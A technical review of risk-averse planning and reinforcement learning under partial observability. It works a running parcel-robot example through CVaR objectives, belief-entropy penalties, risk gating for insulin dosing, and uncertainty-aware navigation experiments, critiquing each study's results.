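For crossing the tile, the penalty is λ times the believed probability of a pit. An accurate belief matches the real frequency of pits on average, so the plans are worth the same as with a penalty on the pit itself: 8 for looking first, 5 for the long route and 4 − 0.2λ for the short route. Looking first remains the best plan at any λ. But the robot can now work out the believed hazard before it moves, instead of having to fall first.

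The robot looks first at every weight only because looking always shows correctly whether there is a pit. Suppose instead that its camera is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a pit. The camera then reports solid floor on 74% of deliveries, and on 2% of all deliveries it reports solid floor when there is a pit. Looking first is worth 7.1 − 0.02λ, and above λ = 105 the robot takes the long route without looking. A designer who chose such a high weight should expect this, since looking no longer prevents every fall.

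### Charging for the worst part of the belief

The average cost is the same for a certain cost of 4 as for a cost of 20 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) proposes applying CVaR, the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases, to the cost of each step. For each action, the planner ranks the states it considers possible by the action's cost in each, then averages the cost over the worst fraction α of the belief.

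Take the cost of 20 with probability 0.2, and let α be 0.25. The worst quarter of the belief consists of the pit, with probability 0.2, and another 0.05 of solid floor. The average cost over that quarter is

(0.2 × 20 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.25 = 16

compared with a mean of 4. For a single hazard less likely than α, CVaR is just the mean divided by α, so here it multiplies the expected cost by 4. A larger penalty weight could do that too, but it would also multiply a certain cost of 4, which CVaR leaves unchanged. Once the probability of a pit reaches 0.25, the charge stays at 20, because it can't exceed the full cost.

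The planner still averages over what it may observe later. If V(b) is the total cost to expect from belief b, then

V(b) = c_α(b, a) + γ · E[V(b′)]

where c_α is the CVaR of the immediate cost and b′ is the next belief. This has the same form as an ordinary planning problem, so existing planners need a change only in how they compute the cost.

If the robot applies this to its whole payoff, again with α = 0.25, crossing blind is worth −14. The long route is still worth 5. Looking first is still worth 8, and would be at any α, because a robot that has looked is certain of the state by the time it picks a route.

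### What the guarantees cover

A realistic planner can't store a belief exactly, so it uses *particles*, weighted samples of the states the agent might be in. It also simulates only a limited number of possible next beliefs at each step. Pariente and Indelman bound the error from each approximation.

The error from simulating too few next beliefs doesn't depend on α. The CVaR cost can be computed exactly for a given set of particles, so it adds no sampling error of its own. The error from using particles instead of the true belief can grow in proportion to 1/α, so its bound at α = 0.1 is ten times the bound for an ordinary average. For this bound to hold, the number of particles has to grow roughly as 1/α².

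These results concern how accurately the planner computes its own objective and don't measure how often the agent will come to harm. The bounds are also very loose. With five further steps to plan and 10,000 simulated beliefs at each step, the first bound still allows an error of about two thirds of the range of possible costs, at 95% confidence, and the search would have 10²⁰ branches.

Particles can also miss a hazard completely. The experiments in the paper used 200 particles. If a planner draws that many directly from its belief, a pit with a probability of 1% appears in none of them about 13% of the time. Neither the average nor the CVaR then includes any penalty for the pit.

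### Applying CVaR to later beliefs

In a companion paper, Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, apply CVaR to the future instead:

V(b) = c(b, a) + γ · CVaR_α[V(b′)]

The immediate cost c is again a plain average over the belief. The planner is pessimistic at every step about which belief it will hold next. The error bounds include a factor of 1/α for each step ahead, which comes to 100,000 over five steps when α = 0.1.

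This version can discourage the robot from looking. After the robot looks, its position is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2. For α of 0.2 or more, the iterated CVaR of looking first is 9 − 1/α, which at α = 0.25 equals 5, the value of the long route. When α is below 0.25, the robot takes the long route without looking.

The result can be worse if the long route is worth less, say 3. On average, looking first is then worth 7.6 and is the best plan. But under iterated CVaR with α = 0.2, looking first is worth 2 and the long route 3. Crossing blind keeps its average value of 4, provided that the designer counts the loss from a fall as part of the crossing step, so a planner meant to be cautious crosses blind. If the designer instead records the loss one step later, when the robot is in the pit, crossing blind is worth −20 and the robot takes the long route.

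Pariente and Indelman compared the two versions on four simulated tasks, each with 500 episodes per planner and α = 0.1. The table gives the average number of dangerous events per episode, such as collisions or steps inside a danger zone, when all the planners were built on POMCPOW, a standard planning algorithm:

| Task | Average cost | CVaR of immediate cost | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation among obstacles | 2.28 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
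| Pushing an object past an obstacle | 2.79 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| Pursuit with danger zones | 4.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Pac-Man | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

With a different underlying algorithm, CVaR of the immediate cost led to the fewest dangerous events in all four tasks. But in the pushing task, the planner using it reached the goal in only 33% of episodes, compared with 64% for the average cost and 71% for iterated CVaR. The object has to pass close to the obstacle, so such a strict planner often made a detour or gave up.

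The pursuit task is a less direct test of hidden states than it seems, because the rewards in its danger zones would be just as random if the agent knew exactly where it was. The zones give a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1. The average is 0, so a planner that considers only the average reward has no reason to avoid them.

The paper's main score is the CVaR cost, which favours the method designed to minimise it. Pariente and Indelman also say that their method had the best average return over the worst tenth of episodes in every task, but their own results show the iterated version ahead in three of the four, two of them only narrowly. They acknowledge that a penalty at each step can understate the risk of a whole episode when costs are correlated over time, as in the warehouse, where there is a pit for both deliveries or for neither.

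### Charging for an uncertain belief

The designer can also penalise the agent for not knowing the state. This requires a reward ρ(b, a) that can be any function of the belief b, and a POMDP with such a reward is called a *ρ-POMDP*. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) explains that the ordinary POMDP is the special case in which ρ is an average over the belief. A penalty on the CVaR of the immediate cost also needs the more general reward, because CVaR depends on the belief but isn't an average over all of it.

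The usual measure of ignorance is the entropy of the belief:

H(b) = −Σ b(s) · log₂ b(s)

The entropy of a belief is 0 when the agent is certain of the state and 1 bit when two states are equally likely. The robot's belief at the door has an entropy of 0.722 bits.

A penalty averaged over the belief can't reward knowledge for its own sake. When the robot looks, its probability of a pit changes from 0.2 to either 0 or 1, but the average is still 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The entropy falls from 0.722 bits to 0 whatever the robot sees. Zhitnikov and Indelman, in *Simplified Risk-aware Decision Making with Belief-dependent Rewards in Partially Observable Domains*, say that averaging hinders the agent from actively reducing its uncertainty. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) says, more cautiously, that state-based rewards address uncertainty only indirectly. The parcel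 robot fits the second description. It looks even without a penalty on uncertainty, but only because the result helps it choose a route.

In practice, designers often keep the averaged reward and add a weighted information term, as *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023) does. Suppose the robot pays κ per bit for the uncertainty it still has when it commits to a route. The table compares this with the charge on value uncertainty for robot C, whose five models disagreed about the pit:

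| Plan | Charge on belief entropy | Charge on value uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Look first | 8 | 8 − 2κ |
| Long route | 5 − 0.72κ | 5 |
| Short route | 4 − 0.72κ | 4 − 12κ |

Increasing the entropy penalty makes looking more attractive, because looking removes the uncertainty that the robot is penalised for. Increasing the penalty on value uncertainty makes looking less attractive, and above κ = 1.5 robot C stops looking, as before.

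Much of this difference comes from timing. The entropy penalty applies when the robot commits to a route, while the value-uncertainty penalty applies when it decides whether to look. If robot C were penalised for value uncertainty only when it committed, looking would be worth 8 at any κ, the long route 5 and the short route 4 − 12κ. That seems better than either column of the table. But the designer would have to specify which actions are commitments, which is difficult because in most tasks an action both changes the situation and reveals something about it.

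Melo and Ribeiro (2005), in *The Use of Transition Entropy in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, added an entropy term of this kind to Q-MDP, a fast approximate method. Q-MDP first solves the problem as if the state were visible and then averages the resulting action values over the belief, so it assigns no value to gathering information. With the entropy term, the method did no worse where Q-MDP already worked well, and it came close to the best performance where Q-MDP failed.

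*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) rewards the agent for the expected drop in entropy when it takes an observation action, and adds nothing when it commits. For the parcel robot, looking first is worth 8 + 0.72κ and the other plans keep their values, so the differences between the plans are the same as with the entropy penalty. The two schemes can lead to different behaviour if uncertainty can return, for example if pits open and close at random between looks. With this bonus, each look subtracts 1 and adds 0.72κ, so above κ = 1.4 the robot gains by staying at the door and looking repeatedly.

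The hidden state can also include facts about how the environment works. *Model Identification Adaptive Control with ρ-POMDP Planning* (2025) links belief-dependent rewards to *dual control*, in which a controller must steer a system while learning how it responds. If robot B treats the unknown frequency of pits as part of the hidden state, its belief also covers its epistemic uncertainty. A penalty on the belief's entropy then encourages exploration, much like the uncertainty bonuses described earlier.

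### Paying for information the robot doesn't need

Now suppose that looking subtracts 4.5 instead of 1, perhaps because the robot has to fetch a lamp. Looking first is then worth 4.5, and the long route, at 5, is the best plan. With a charge of 1 per bit, the values become:

- Look first: 4.5
- Long route: 5 − 0.722 = 4.278
- Short route: 4 − 0.722 = 3.278

The robot looks, which lowers its task reward by 0.5 per delivery on average. The long route avoids the tile, so its value doesn't depend on whether there is a pit. The penalty applies anyway, because the robot is still uncertain about the pit when it sets off.

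With the charge, the most the robot will give up to look rises from 4 to 4 + 0.722κ, and the extra amount is unrelated to the benefit of looking. The problem grows with the number of irrelevant facts the hidden state contains. If a cupboard along the way could be any of eight equally likely colours, the robot starts with another 3 bits of uncertainty. At κ = 1, it would give up almost 3 in reward to find out the colour.

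A penalty on belief entropy, like the penalty on unpredictable trajectories, doesn't measure danger. When the probability of a pit rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the penalty falls even though the danger has increased.

Some extra looking may be worthwhile if the agent's initial belief is wrong. In *POMDP solving*, Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel, Farges and colleagues (2010) give an example of an agent that is in one of two states and has two actions, each of which earns 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other. The agent can also give up 0.5 of reward to find out which state it is in. If it maximises its average reward, it looks only when it gives each state a probability of at least 0.25. If it gives the first state a probability of 0.2, it acts at once, because it expects to earn 0.6 by acting and 0.5 by looking first.

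The agent in their modified version maximises

(1 − λ) · reward − λ · entropy

summed over the steps. By their formula, a λ above about 0.17 is enough to make the agent look in this case. If it is in the less likely state, it then earns 0.5 instead of losing 1. If it is in the more likely one, it earns 0.5 instead of 1. On average it loses 0.1 if its belief is accurate, but it gains if the first state really occurs more than a quarter of the time.

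Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues recommend the entropy term when the initial belief may not match the real frequencies. They also argue that the ordinary objective gives an inaccurate estimate of the reward the agent will receive. That is true for any particular hidden state, but the errors cancel on average if the belief is accurate. In their counterexample, the agent knows its starting state and every action leaves it equally uncertain, so the entropy term lowers all the values by the same amount and doesn't change which action is best.

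The entropy charge would help the parcel robot only if the robot had overestimated how often pits appear. When looking subtracts 4.5, it beats the long route only if pits appear on fewer than 10% of deliveries. If the robot has underestimated the frequency of pits, the charge makes it waste even more.

### Limits instead of charges

Designers who find it hard to choose a weight can set a limit on risk instead, as Geibel and Wysotzki did. In *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit for hidden states: one on the probability of entering a bad state, and one on the probability that the total payoff falls below a threshold. Their example compares a policy that earns 10,000 with probability 1/100, and otherwise nothing, with one that earns 100 with probability 99/100. The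 first has the higher average payoff, 100 against 99, but a requirement to earn at least 100 in 90% of cases rules it out, even if it never enters a state that anyone would label dangerous.

Adding the time and the payoff so far to the state can turn a limit on payoff into a limit on states. Jiang and colleagues did much the same with accumulated cost. Here too, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, and policies that never do so can earn far less within the same limit.

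Planners can also underestimate risk if they run out of time. Chatterjee and colleagues describe an existing algorithm that assigns the lowest plausible risk to situations it hasn't yet examined. In their example, the risk limit is 2/3, but if the algorithm stops early, it can choose a policy with an estimated risk of 1/4 and a true risk of 3/4. Their own algorithm starts with a risk estimate of 1 and lowers it only as it finds enough outcomes above the threshold.

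### What algorithms can solve and learn

The parcel problem has only three plans, so they are easy to compare. But finding the best risk-averse policy for a POMDP over an unlimited number of steps is *undecidable* in general, which means that no algorithm can solve every such problem. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) derives this from an earlier theorem about POMDPs. The paper's risk measures include the ordinary average, so the difficulty seems to come mainly from the hidden state rather than from the aversion to risk.

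The paper works around this by having the agent keep one of a fixed number of memory states instead of a full belief. Each new observation determines the probabilities of the agent's next action and memory state. For a robot that looks at the tile from the far end of the corridor, three memory states could be enough: "not looked", "solid floor" and "pit".

A controller with limited memory and its environment together form a system with finitely many states, and standard convex optimisation can compute the system's risk. The algorithm improves the memory states one at a time. When it can't improve any of them, it looks for beliefs where one more step of planning would reduce the risk, and adds memory states to handle them. The resulting controller's risk is an upper bound on the lowest possible risk, so a better policy may exist, but the bound doesn't show how much better it could be.

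This all assumes that the agent already has a model of the environment. Learning the model is harder when the agent never finds out which states it was in. Zhang, Chen and Huang (2024), in *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation*, study the case in which the agent can review the hidden states after each episode. This is possible in a simulator, which has a record of the true state. For the parcel robot, someone would report after every delivery whether there was a pit, even if the robot took the long route. The robot could then learn how common pits are without crossing the tile, and correct an overestimate of the risk that would otherwise make it keep avoiding the tile.

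Their algorithm maximises the entropic risk measure and adds an exploration bonus. With high probability, its regret over K episodes of H steps grows no faster than about √K. The bound also contains the factor

(e^{βH} − 1)/(βH)

where β is the degree of risk aversion and each reward is between 0 and 1. Zhang, Chen and Huang describe the bound as polynomial, but this factor is exponential in βH. At β = 0.1, it is about 1.7 for episodes of 10 steps and about 2,200 for episodes of 100 steps. They report that the bound nearly matches known lower limits when the agent can see the state, which suggests that the exponential factor comes from the risk measure and not from the hidden state.

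## Experiments with learning agents that see only part of the state

Most agents cannot see the hidden states even after an episode ends, so they must judge danger from what they observed at the time. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that does this without keeping a belief over the hidden states. It predicts how likely each available action is to cause harm soon. The agent uses this prediction both as a state penalty and to determine how it treats disagreement among its value estimates.

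### How risk gating works

At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It summarises its recent observations and actions. In the main experiments on insulin dosing, the summary covers 8 steps, or 24 minutes.
2. For each action a, a learned predictor estimates the hazard ρ(a), a number from 0 to 1 for the risk of a safety violation within a short time.
3. An ensemble of five value functions rates each action. If Q⁺ is the highest rating and Q⁻ the lowest, the action's *gated value* is (1 − ρ)Q⁺ + ρQ⁻.
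4. The agent rules out every action with a hazard above a threshold, 0.25 by default, and takes the remaining action with the highest gated value. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest hazard.

During training, the agent receives r − λρ(a) instead of the task reward r. The term λρ(a) is a state penalty on predicted danger, so a risky action reduces the agent's reward even when nothing goes wrong.

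The gated value looks like a decision penalty that grows with the hazard. Rearranging it shows something else:

gated value = ½(Q⁺ + Q⁻) + (½ − ρ)(Q⁺ − Q⁻)

The first term is the midpoint of the two ratings, and the second depends on how far apart they are. Disagreement lowers the value if ρ is above ½ and raises it, as an exploration bonus would, if ρ is below ½. With a threshold of 0.25, every action that passes the filter gets the bonus. At this setting the gate is always optimistic compared with the midpoint, although Liu and colleagues present it as a form of pessimism.

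The parcel robots show the effect. Crossing blind has a hazard of 0.2, and the other two plans have a hazard of 0. If each robot has one value function per model of the building, the gated values before any reward penalty are:

| Robot | Look first | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (knows the odds) | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| B (chance of a pit is 0 or 0.4) | 9 | 5 | 7.6 |
| C (one model in five has a pit) | 9 | 5 | 4 |

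All three robots look first, and a larger λ doesn't change that, because looking has no hazard. But robot C stops looking when the decision penalty is large.

If the robots can't look, A and C take the long route, but B still crosses the tile. Its expected return from crossing is only 4, but the gate gives most of the weight to the more optimistic of its two models. The reward penalty λ would have to exceed 13 to keep B off the tile.

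A short memory causes a different problem. If the robot saw a pit ten steps ago but its summary covers only the last eight, the predicted hazard returns to 0.2, although the true hazard is 1. Liu and colleagues bound this kind of error for an idealised version of their method. The bound shrinks exponentially as the memory gets longer, provided that old observations lose their relevance exponentially. They also prove that the filter will intervene when an action is unsafe, but the proof assumes that, with enough data, the prediction from recent observations approaches the true hazard given the entire history. This assumption fails when the summary no longer covers the pit, however much data there is.

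### Insulin doses for virtual patients

The first tests used a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Every 3 minutes, the controller reads a glucose sensor and chooses an insulin dose. It can't observe meals or how much earlier insulin has yet to act, though its summary includes an estimate of the latter. It trained for a month on each virtual patient, and the evaluation covered the following 14 days. The table gives the percentage of time that 10 virtual patients spent with glucose in the target range, below 70 mg/dL and above 180 mg/dL:

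| Method | Adults: in range | Below 70 | Above 180 | Adolescents: in range | Below 70 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gating | 82.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 71.6 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| PID controller | 80.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 66.6 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| PPO | 77.3 | 2.2 | 20.5 | 65.7 | 13.8 | 20.5 |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0 | 1.9 | 22.1 | 66.3 | 13.3 | 20.4 |
| Belief planning | 74.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 56.9 | 10.0 | 33.1 |

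Risk gating kept both groups in range the longest. For adults, it beat the PID controller by 1.6 percentage points, while the standard deviation between patients was at least 12 points for both methods.

The hazard in the paper's theoretical analysis is low glucose, and other methods did better than risk gating at avoiding it. Adults under risk gating spent about 14 hours of the two weeks below 70 mg/dL, compared with about 7 hours under PPO, which has no special safety mechanism. Among adolescents, belief planning resulted in the least time below 70 but much more time above 180. The PID controller resulted in the least time above 180 in both groups.

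Risk gating was also much faster than belief planning, with a total runtime of 144 seconds against 1,351 for adults. Each decision took 4 milliseconds instead of 62, which makes little difference here because the controller has 3 minutes to decide. It would matter for a robot that has to react quickly.

These trials had other safeguards besides the learned hazard. A rule-based teacher chose the doses at the start of training, and fixed rules withheld insulin whenever glucose was clearly too low or falling dangerously. Liu and colleagues report no trial without these safeguards, so some of the good results may be due to them.

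### Navigation and a misleading ratio

The second set of tests used the navigation tasks PointGoal1 and PointCircle1, which Spoor and colleagues also used:

| Method | PointGoal1 reward | PointGoal1 cost | PointCircle1 reward | PointCircle1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.4 | 109.9 | 25.2 | 278.5 |
| PPO with the Lagrangian method | 8.1 | 90.3 | 23.1 | 264.6 |
| CPO | −0.1 | 25.7 | 4.2 | 61.3 |
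| PCPO | −0.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 51.7 |
| Belief planning | −0.7 | 101.5 | 9.5 | 237.2 |
| Risk gating | 5.4 | 36.9 | 10.9 | 106.5 |

The algorithms CPO and PCPO try to keep every policy update within a cost limit. On both tasks, they had lower costs than risk gating, and PPO earned more reward than risk gating. Risk gating fell in between, which may be a sensible compromise. But if the cost limit is 25, as in some of Spoor and colleagues' tests, risk gating's cost was about 1.5 times the limit on PointGoal1 and more than four times the limit on PointCircle1.

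Liu and colleagues emphasise that risk gating had the highest ratio of reward to cost on both tasks. This ratio depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. Giving every agent an extra 10 per episode on PointGoal1 need not change how any of them behaves, but it would raise PCPO's ratio to 1.6 and risk gating's only to 0.4.

The other methods may also have performed far below their best. On PointGoal1, Spoor and colleagues' agent with the best fixed penalty weight earned a reward of 23.8 at a cost of 25.5. That reward is more than twice what unconstrained PPO earned in Liu and colleagues' study, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the studies may differ in what the agents could observe and how long they trained. Liu and colleagues ran all their experiments on a laptop without a separate graphics processor, which may have limited training. Their results therefore don't show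 that risk gating would beat a well-trained agent with an ordinary state penalty.

### Which part of the method matters?

Risk gating combines a reward penalty, a gate and a filter, so it would help to know what each contributes. Liu and colleagues varied four settings:

- **The filter's threshold** had a clear effect. Raising it let riskier doses through and could substantially increase the time patients spent with low glucose.
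- **The reward penalty λ** affected both reward and cost, but not in a steady way. With λ = 0, costs were relatively high. Values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave good compromises, and 0.85 favoured lower costs.
- **The length of the memory** made little difference close to the default of 24 minutes.
- **The size of the ensemble** made little difference beyond a few members.

At λ = 0, the agent still received an ordinary state penalty for actual danger, so this test removes only the penalty on predicted danger. It shows that the prediction adds something to the reward, at least at some weights.

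The evidence for the gate is weaker. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates tends to widen as an ensemble grows. If the estimates vary independently around the same value, the gap is about twice as wide with five members as with two. So if the gate strongly influenced the agent's choices, the ensemble's size should matter, but it mattered little. A direct test would replace the gated value with the ensemble's average and change nothing else, but the paper doesn't describe such a run, or one without the filter.

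Liu and colleagues also compared the agent's predicted hazard over the last 48 hours of a glucose trial with the hazard they calculated afterwards, and found a correlation of 0.998. Both used the same formula, but the later calculation used the patient's actual next glucose response instead of the predicted one. The correlation therefore shows that the agent can predict glucose one step ahead, but not that the formula measures medical danger correctly.

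The predicted hazard exceeded the threshold on 47.6% of steps in this check. If that figure refers to the doses the agent chose, then no dose passed the filter on those steps, so the agent took the least hazardous dose and the filter did not affect its choice.

### When to surface

The effect of a state penalty is easier to see when an agent has no other reason to be careful. *When to Localize?* (Shek, Torshizi and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulated underwater robot that has to surface to find out where it is. Surfacing interrupts its work, but if the robot stays down too long, it can drift into rocks. The robot moves on a grid, and each move goes forward with probability 0.8 and otherwise drifts left or right.

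The robot knows the map and uses 100 particles to represent its belief about its position. The share of particles that have hit an obstacle is the estimated collision probability. The policy receives this estimate and the distance to the goal, and it has a memory of earlier steps. The robot receives a reward of −1 each time it surfaces.

RiskRL, the agent that Shek and colleagues propose, also has a state penalty for failure, with a weight λ that the Lagrangian method adjusts during training. They write the penalty as a bonus for every safe step minus a constant. With a failure limit of 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.9, a safe step adds at most 0.04λ and a failure subtracts at least 0.96λ, so the penalty works much like the state penalties described earlier. They compare RiskRL with BaseRL, which has a fixed penalty of 256 for a collision.

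Both agents trained on one map. On two unfamiliar maps, RiskRL reached the goal in 57% and 61% of runs, while the next best method reached it in 31% and 29%. RiskRL surfaced only slightly more often than a rule that surfaces after every third move. BaseRL surfaced only 4.8 and 2.6 times per run on average.

This doesn't seem to be because BaseRL's penalty was too small. Even a collision 50 steps away subtracts about 20 after discounting, as much as 20 immediate surfacings. RiskRL also had networks twice as wide, a different discount factor and 12 hours of training instead of 8. Any of these could have helped it on new maps, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of adjusting the weight.

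Shek and colleagues say that only RiskRL met the risk limit. Its failure rate on the first new map was 43%, slightly above the 40% they describe as allowed, though with 100 runs the difference could easily be chance. They also report that raising the limit makes the agent *more* cautious, which would make sense if the limit were a required success rate but not if it were an allowed failure rate.

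Neither agent receives a penalty for being unsure of its position. RiskRL surfaces because this lowers its chance of hitting something, and the parcel robot looks at the tile for the same reason. In one run, RiskRL surfaced most often in a narrow tunnel and less often in the open water beyond. This suggests that a state penalty can lead an agent to seek information where it is useful, provided the agent can tell how uncertain it is.

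### Avoiding actions with unstable values

In *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Shahrooei and Baheri (2025) train an agent to avoid actions whose estimated values keep changing, with no extra penalty for dangerous states. They build on SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates each value using the action the agent actually takes next.

In each state, the method turns the agent's current action values into shares that add up to 1. It does the same with the *target values*, the new estimates towards which learning is moving the current ones. *Optimal transport*, a mathematical theory of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, then gives a distance W between the two sets of shares. For each action, the method calculates how much share has to flow out, subtracts how much has to flow in, and divides the size of the result by W. This gives U(s, a), and the agent chooses the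 action with the highest

Q(s, a) − βU(s, a)

The method subtracts U when the agent chooses an action, not from the reward, so the penalty doesn't pass back to earlier states.

The transport calculation matters less than it appears to. Whatever route the shares take, the outflow from an action minus the inflow is just its current share minus its target share. So

U(s, a) = |current share − target share| / W

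and W is the same for every action in a state. If the current shares of three actions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the target shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first and third actions get the same penalty and the second gets none. With only two actions, one share rises by exactly as much as the other falls. The penalties are then always equal and can't affect the choice.

Shahrooei and Baheri describe the uncertainty that U measures as aleatoric. Random outcomes do keep values changing, but values also change while the agent is still learning, so U reflects both. U also doesn't necessarily shrink as learning settles, because if every change in share halves, the simplest version of W halves too and U stays the same.

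They also argue that a large enough β makes the agent visit hazardous states less often. This assumes that U is larger for actions that lead to hazards. But an action that always ends in the same fall can have a stable value, so its U needn't be large.

The method worked well in tests where the agent could see the state. On a cliff-walking task, it averaged 21.7 failures, compared with 72.7 for SARSA and 61.5 for Q-learning, and its average return was also higher.

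The partially observable test had a rover cross a grid with hidden obstacles. When the rover is next to an obstacle, it may learn the exact location or only which nearby cells are likely to contain one. Every step subtracts 2 and every collision subtracts 10. Shahrooei and Baheri compared their method with SARSA(λ), a version of SARSA that updates several past steps at once:

| Grid and degree of partial observability | SARSA(λ) return | Risk-averse return | SARSA(λ) collisions | Risk-averse collisions |
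|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10, low | −155.0 | −150.0 | 2,805.7 | 2,663.5 |
| 10 × 10, high | −247.7 | −264.0 | 9,039.3 | 8,948.2 |
| 30 × 30, high | −1,020.7 | −1,024.7 | 30,026.7 | 30,026.7 |

When the agent could see more of the state, the penalty reduced collisions by 5% and slightly improved the return. When the agent could see less, the penalty reduced collisions by only 1%, and the return was lower than without the penalty. The standard deviation of the return was around 100 on the small grid, so neither difference in return is large by comparison.

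On the big grid, the two agents had the same average number of collisions to two decimal places. Two different algorithms would be unlikely to match this closely unless the penalty had almost no effect on where the rover went or the table contains a mistake.

Shahrooei and Baheri suggest that the method works poorly when different states produce similar observations. Suppose the rover receives the same observation in two places, and moving east is safe in one but hits an obstacle in the other. Its estimate of the value of moving east keeps changing as it visits one place and then the other. The penalty may push the rover towards another action, but the rover still can't tell which place it is in. Unlike the underwater robot, it has no separate action for finding out.

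### Certainty where it matters

A boat needs to know its position more precisely beside a fountain than in the middle of a lake. In *GUIDEd Agents*, Puthumanaillam, Padrao and colleagues (2024) based a method on this difference and tested it with a real boat. By default, the boat has only a noisy estimate of its position. It can request an exact GPS fix, but each fix reduces its reward, as if every use of GPS risked giving away its location.

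The boat receives an instruction in ordinary language, such as to visit the dock while avoiding one corner of the lake. GUIDE, as the method is called, compares the instruction with patches of an overhead image and scores each patch:

0.5 × relevance to the task + 0.3 × relevance to its restrictions + 0.2 × environmental factors

Puthumanaillam and colleagues call the result a map of acceptable uncertainty. Since the score rises with a place's importance, it is easier to read as a map of how much certainty the boat needs in each place. The policy receives the score for the boat's location and the boat's current uncertainty about its position. GUIDE doesn't subtract either number from the reward, so the agent has to learn when a GPS fix is worthwhile from its task reward and the penalty for using GPS.

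One of the alternatives was an ordinary uncertainty penalty. It used the same algorithm, SAC, but subtracted 0.4 times the boat's position uncertainty from the reward, wherever the boat was. Others used an ensemble of ten value functions to estimate epistemic uncertainty, or optimised CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes. The table shows the average percentage of each task that the agents completed, over 50 runs per type of task:

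| Agent | Reach a waypoint | Avoid an area | Follow a perimeter | Several goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 67.2 | 71.3 | 44.3 | 31.3 |
| SAC with uncertainty penalty | 82.1 | 83.2 | 51.6 | 42.9 |
| Ensemble | 75.9 | 79.6 | 56.3 | 37.7 |
| CVaR | 68.8 | 78.4 | 41.6 | 30.9 |
| GUIDE | 95.7 | 87.4 | 85.6 | 81.7 |

The uniform penalty improved on plain SAC in all seven types of task, by 4 to 15 percentage points. This penalty applies to uncertainty about the state, so the agent can reduce the penalty by taking a GPS fix, much as the entropy penalty encouraged the parcel robot to look. But it slightly lowered the average reward in the task of exploring part of the lake, from 486 to 474. Plain SAC already completed 89% of that task, so extra precision could help less.

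GUIDE completed far more of its tasks than the agent with the uniform penalty did, especially when the tasks had several goals. Puthumanaillam and colleagues say that the uniform penalty made the boat too careful in open water and not careful enough near obstacles. But GUIDE could also see how uncertain the boat was, and the agent with the uniform penalty could not. The researchers did not test an agent that sees its uncertainty but not the map, which they would need to do to find out how much the map itself contributed.

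A hand-written rule that switched to GPS within 3.5 metres of obstacles and other important places completed 62.4% of the avoidance tasks, fewer than plain SAC, so knowing where the obstacles are wasn't enough by itself. A version of GUIDE that used PPO instead of SAC did better than GUIDE on those tasks, completing 89.6%.

*Enhancing Robot Navigation Policies with Task-Specific Uncertainty Managements* (Puthumanaillam, Padrao and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the work, gives the same results for the other methods and slightly different ones for GUIDE, such as 83.7% instead of 85.6% on perimeter tasks. Neither set of results includes the number of collisions. The agents may have completed more of their tasks by navigating more accurately, by avoiding accidents or both.

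A designer could also use such a map to set the weight of an uncertainty penalty. For the parcel robot, the weight would be κ on the suspect tile and 0 elsewhere. When the robot needs a lamp to look, it then takes the long route without fetching one, whereas a uniform penalty made it fetch the lamp for information it didn't need. This approach shares a weakness with state penalties, because if the map misses a dangerous place, the robot has no extra reason to reduce its uncertainty there.

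### No direct comparison of the two penalties

A brief search found no study that compares a state penalty with a decision penalty in the same partially observable task. The boat experiment by Puthumanaillam and colleagues comes closest, since it tests a penalty on position uncertainty, an ensemble and CVaR on the same tasks, but they describe no agent that is penalised for entering hazardous places. Shek and colleagues compare two ways of penalising failure but do not test penalties on uncertainty. Liu and colleagues use both signals at once and do not test the gate separately.

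Comparing results across these studies can't fill the gap. The hidden part of the state differs between glucose dosing, a grid of rocks and a real lake, and only some of the agents can act to find out more about it. The penalty weights are also in different units. Liu and colleagues' λ multiplies a predicted hazard between 0 and 1, Shek and colleagues' 256 applies to an actual collision, and the 0.4 in the boat experiment multiplies a measure of position uncertainty. Someone chose each weight by hand, so a poor result might reflect a badly chosen weight instead of the wrong kind of penalty.

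*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison, although it concerns a different question. It keeps the task and the cost limit of about 0.692 the same and changes what the agent can see. The best policy within the limit earns a reward of 4.162 when the state is visible, while an approximately optimal policy earns 3.426, or 18% less, when the state is partly hidden. The latter policy tends to move towards the edge of the grid from some unsafe cells instead of using the central corridor. Removing the limit under partial observability raises the reward to 3.898 but nearly doubles the cost to 1.302. A planner with a model of the environment computed these policies, so the 18% gap doesn't include any difficulty in learning them.

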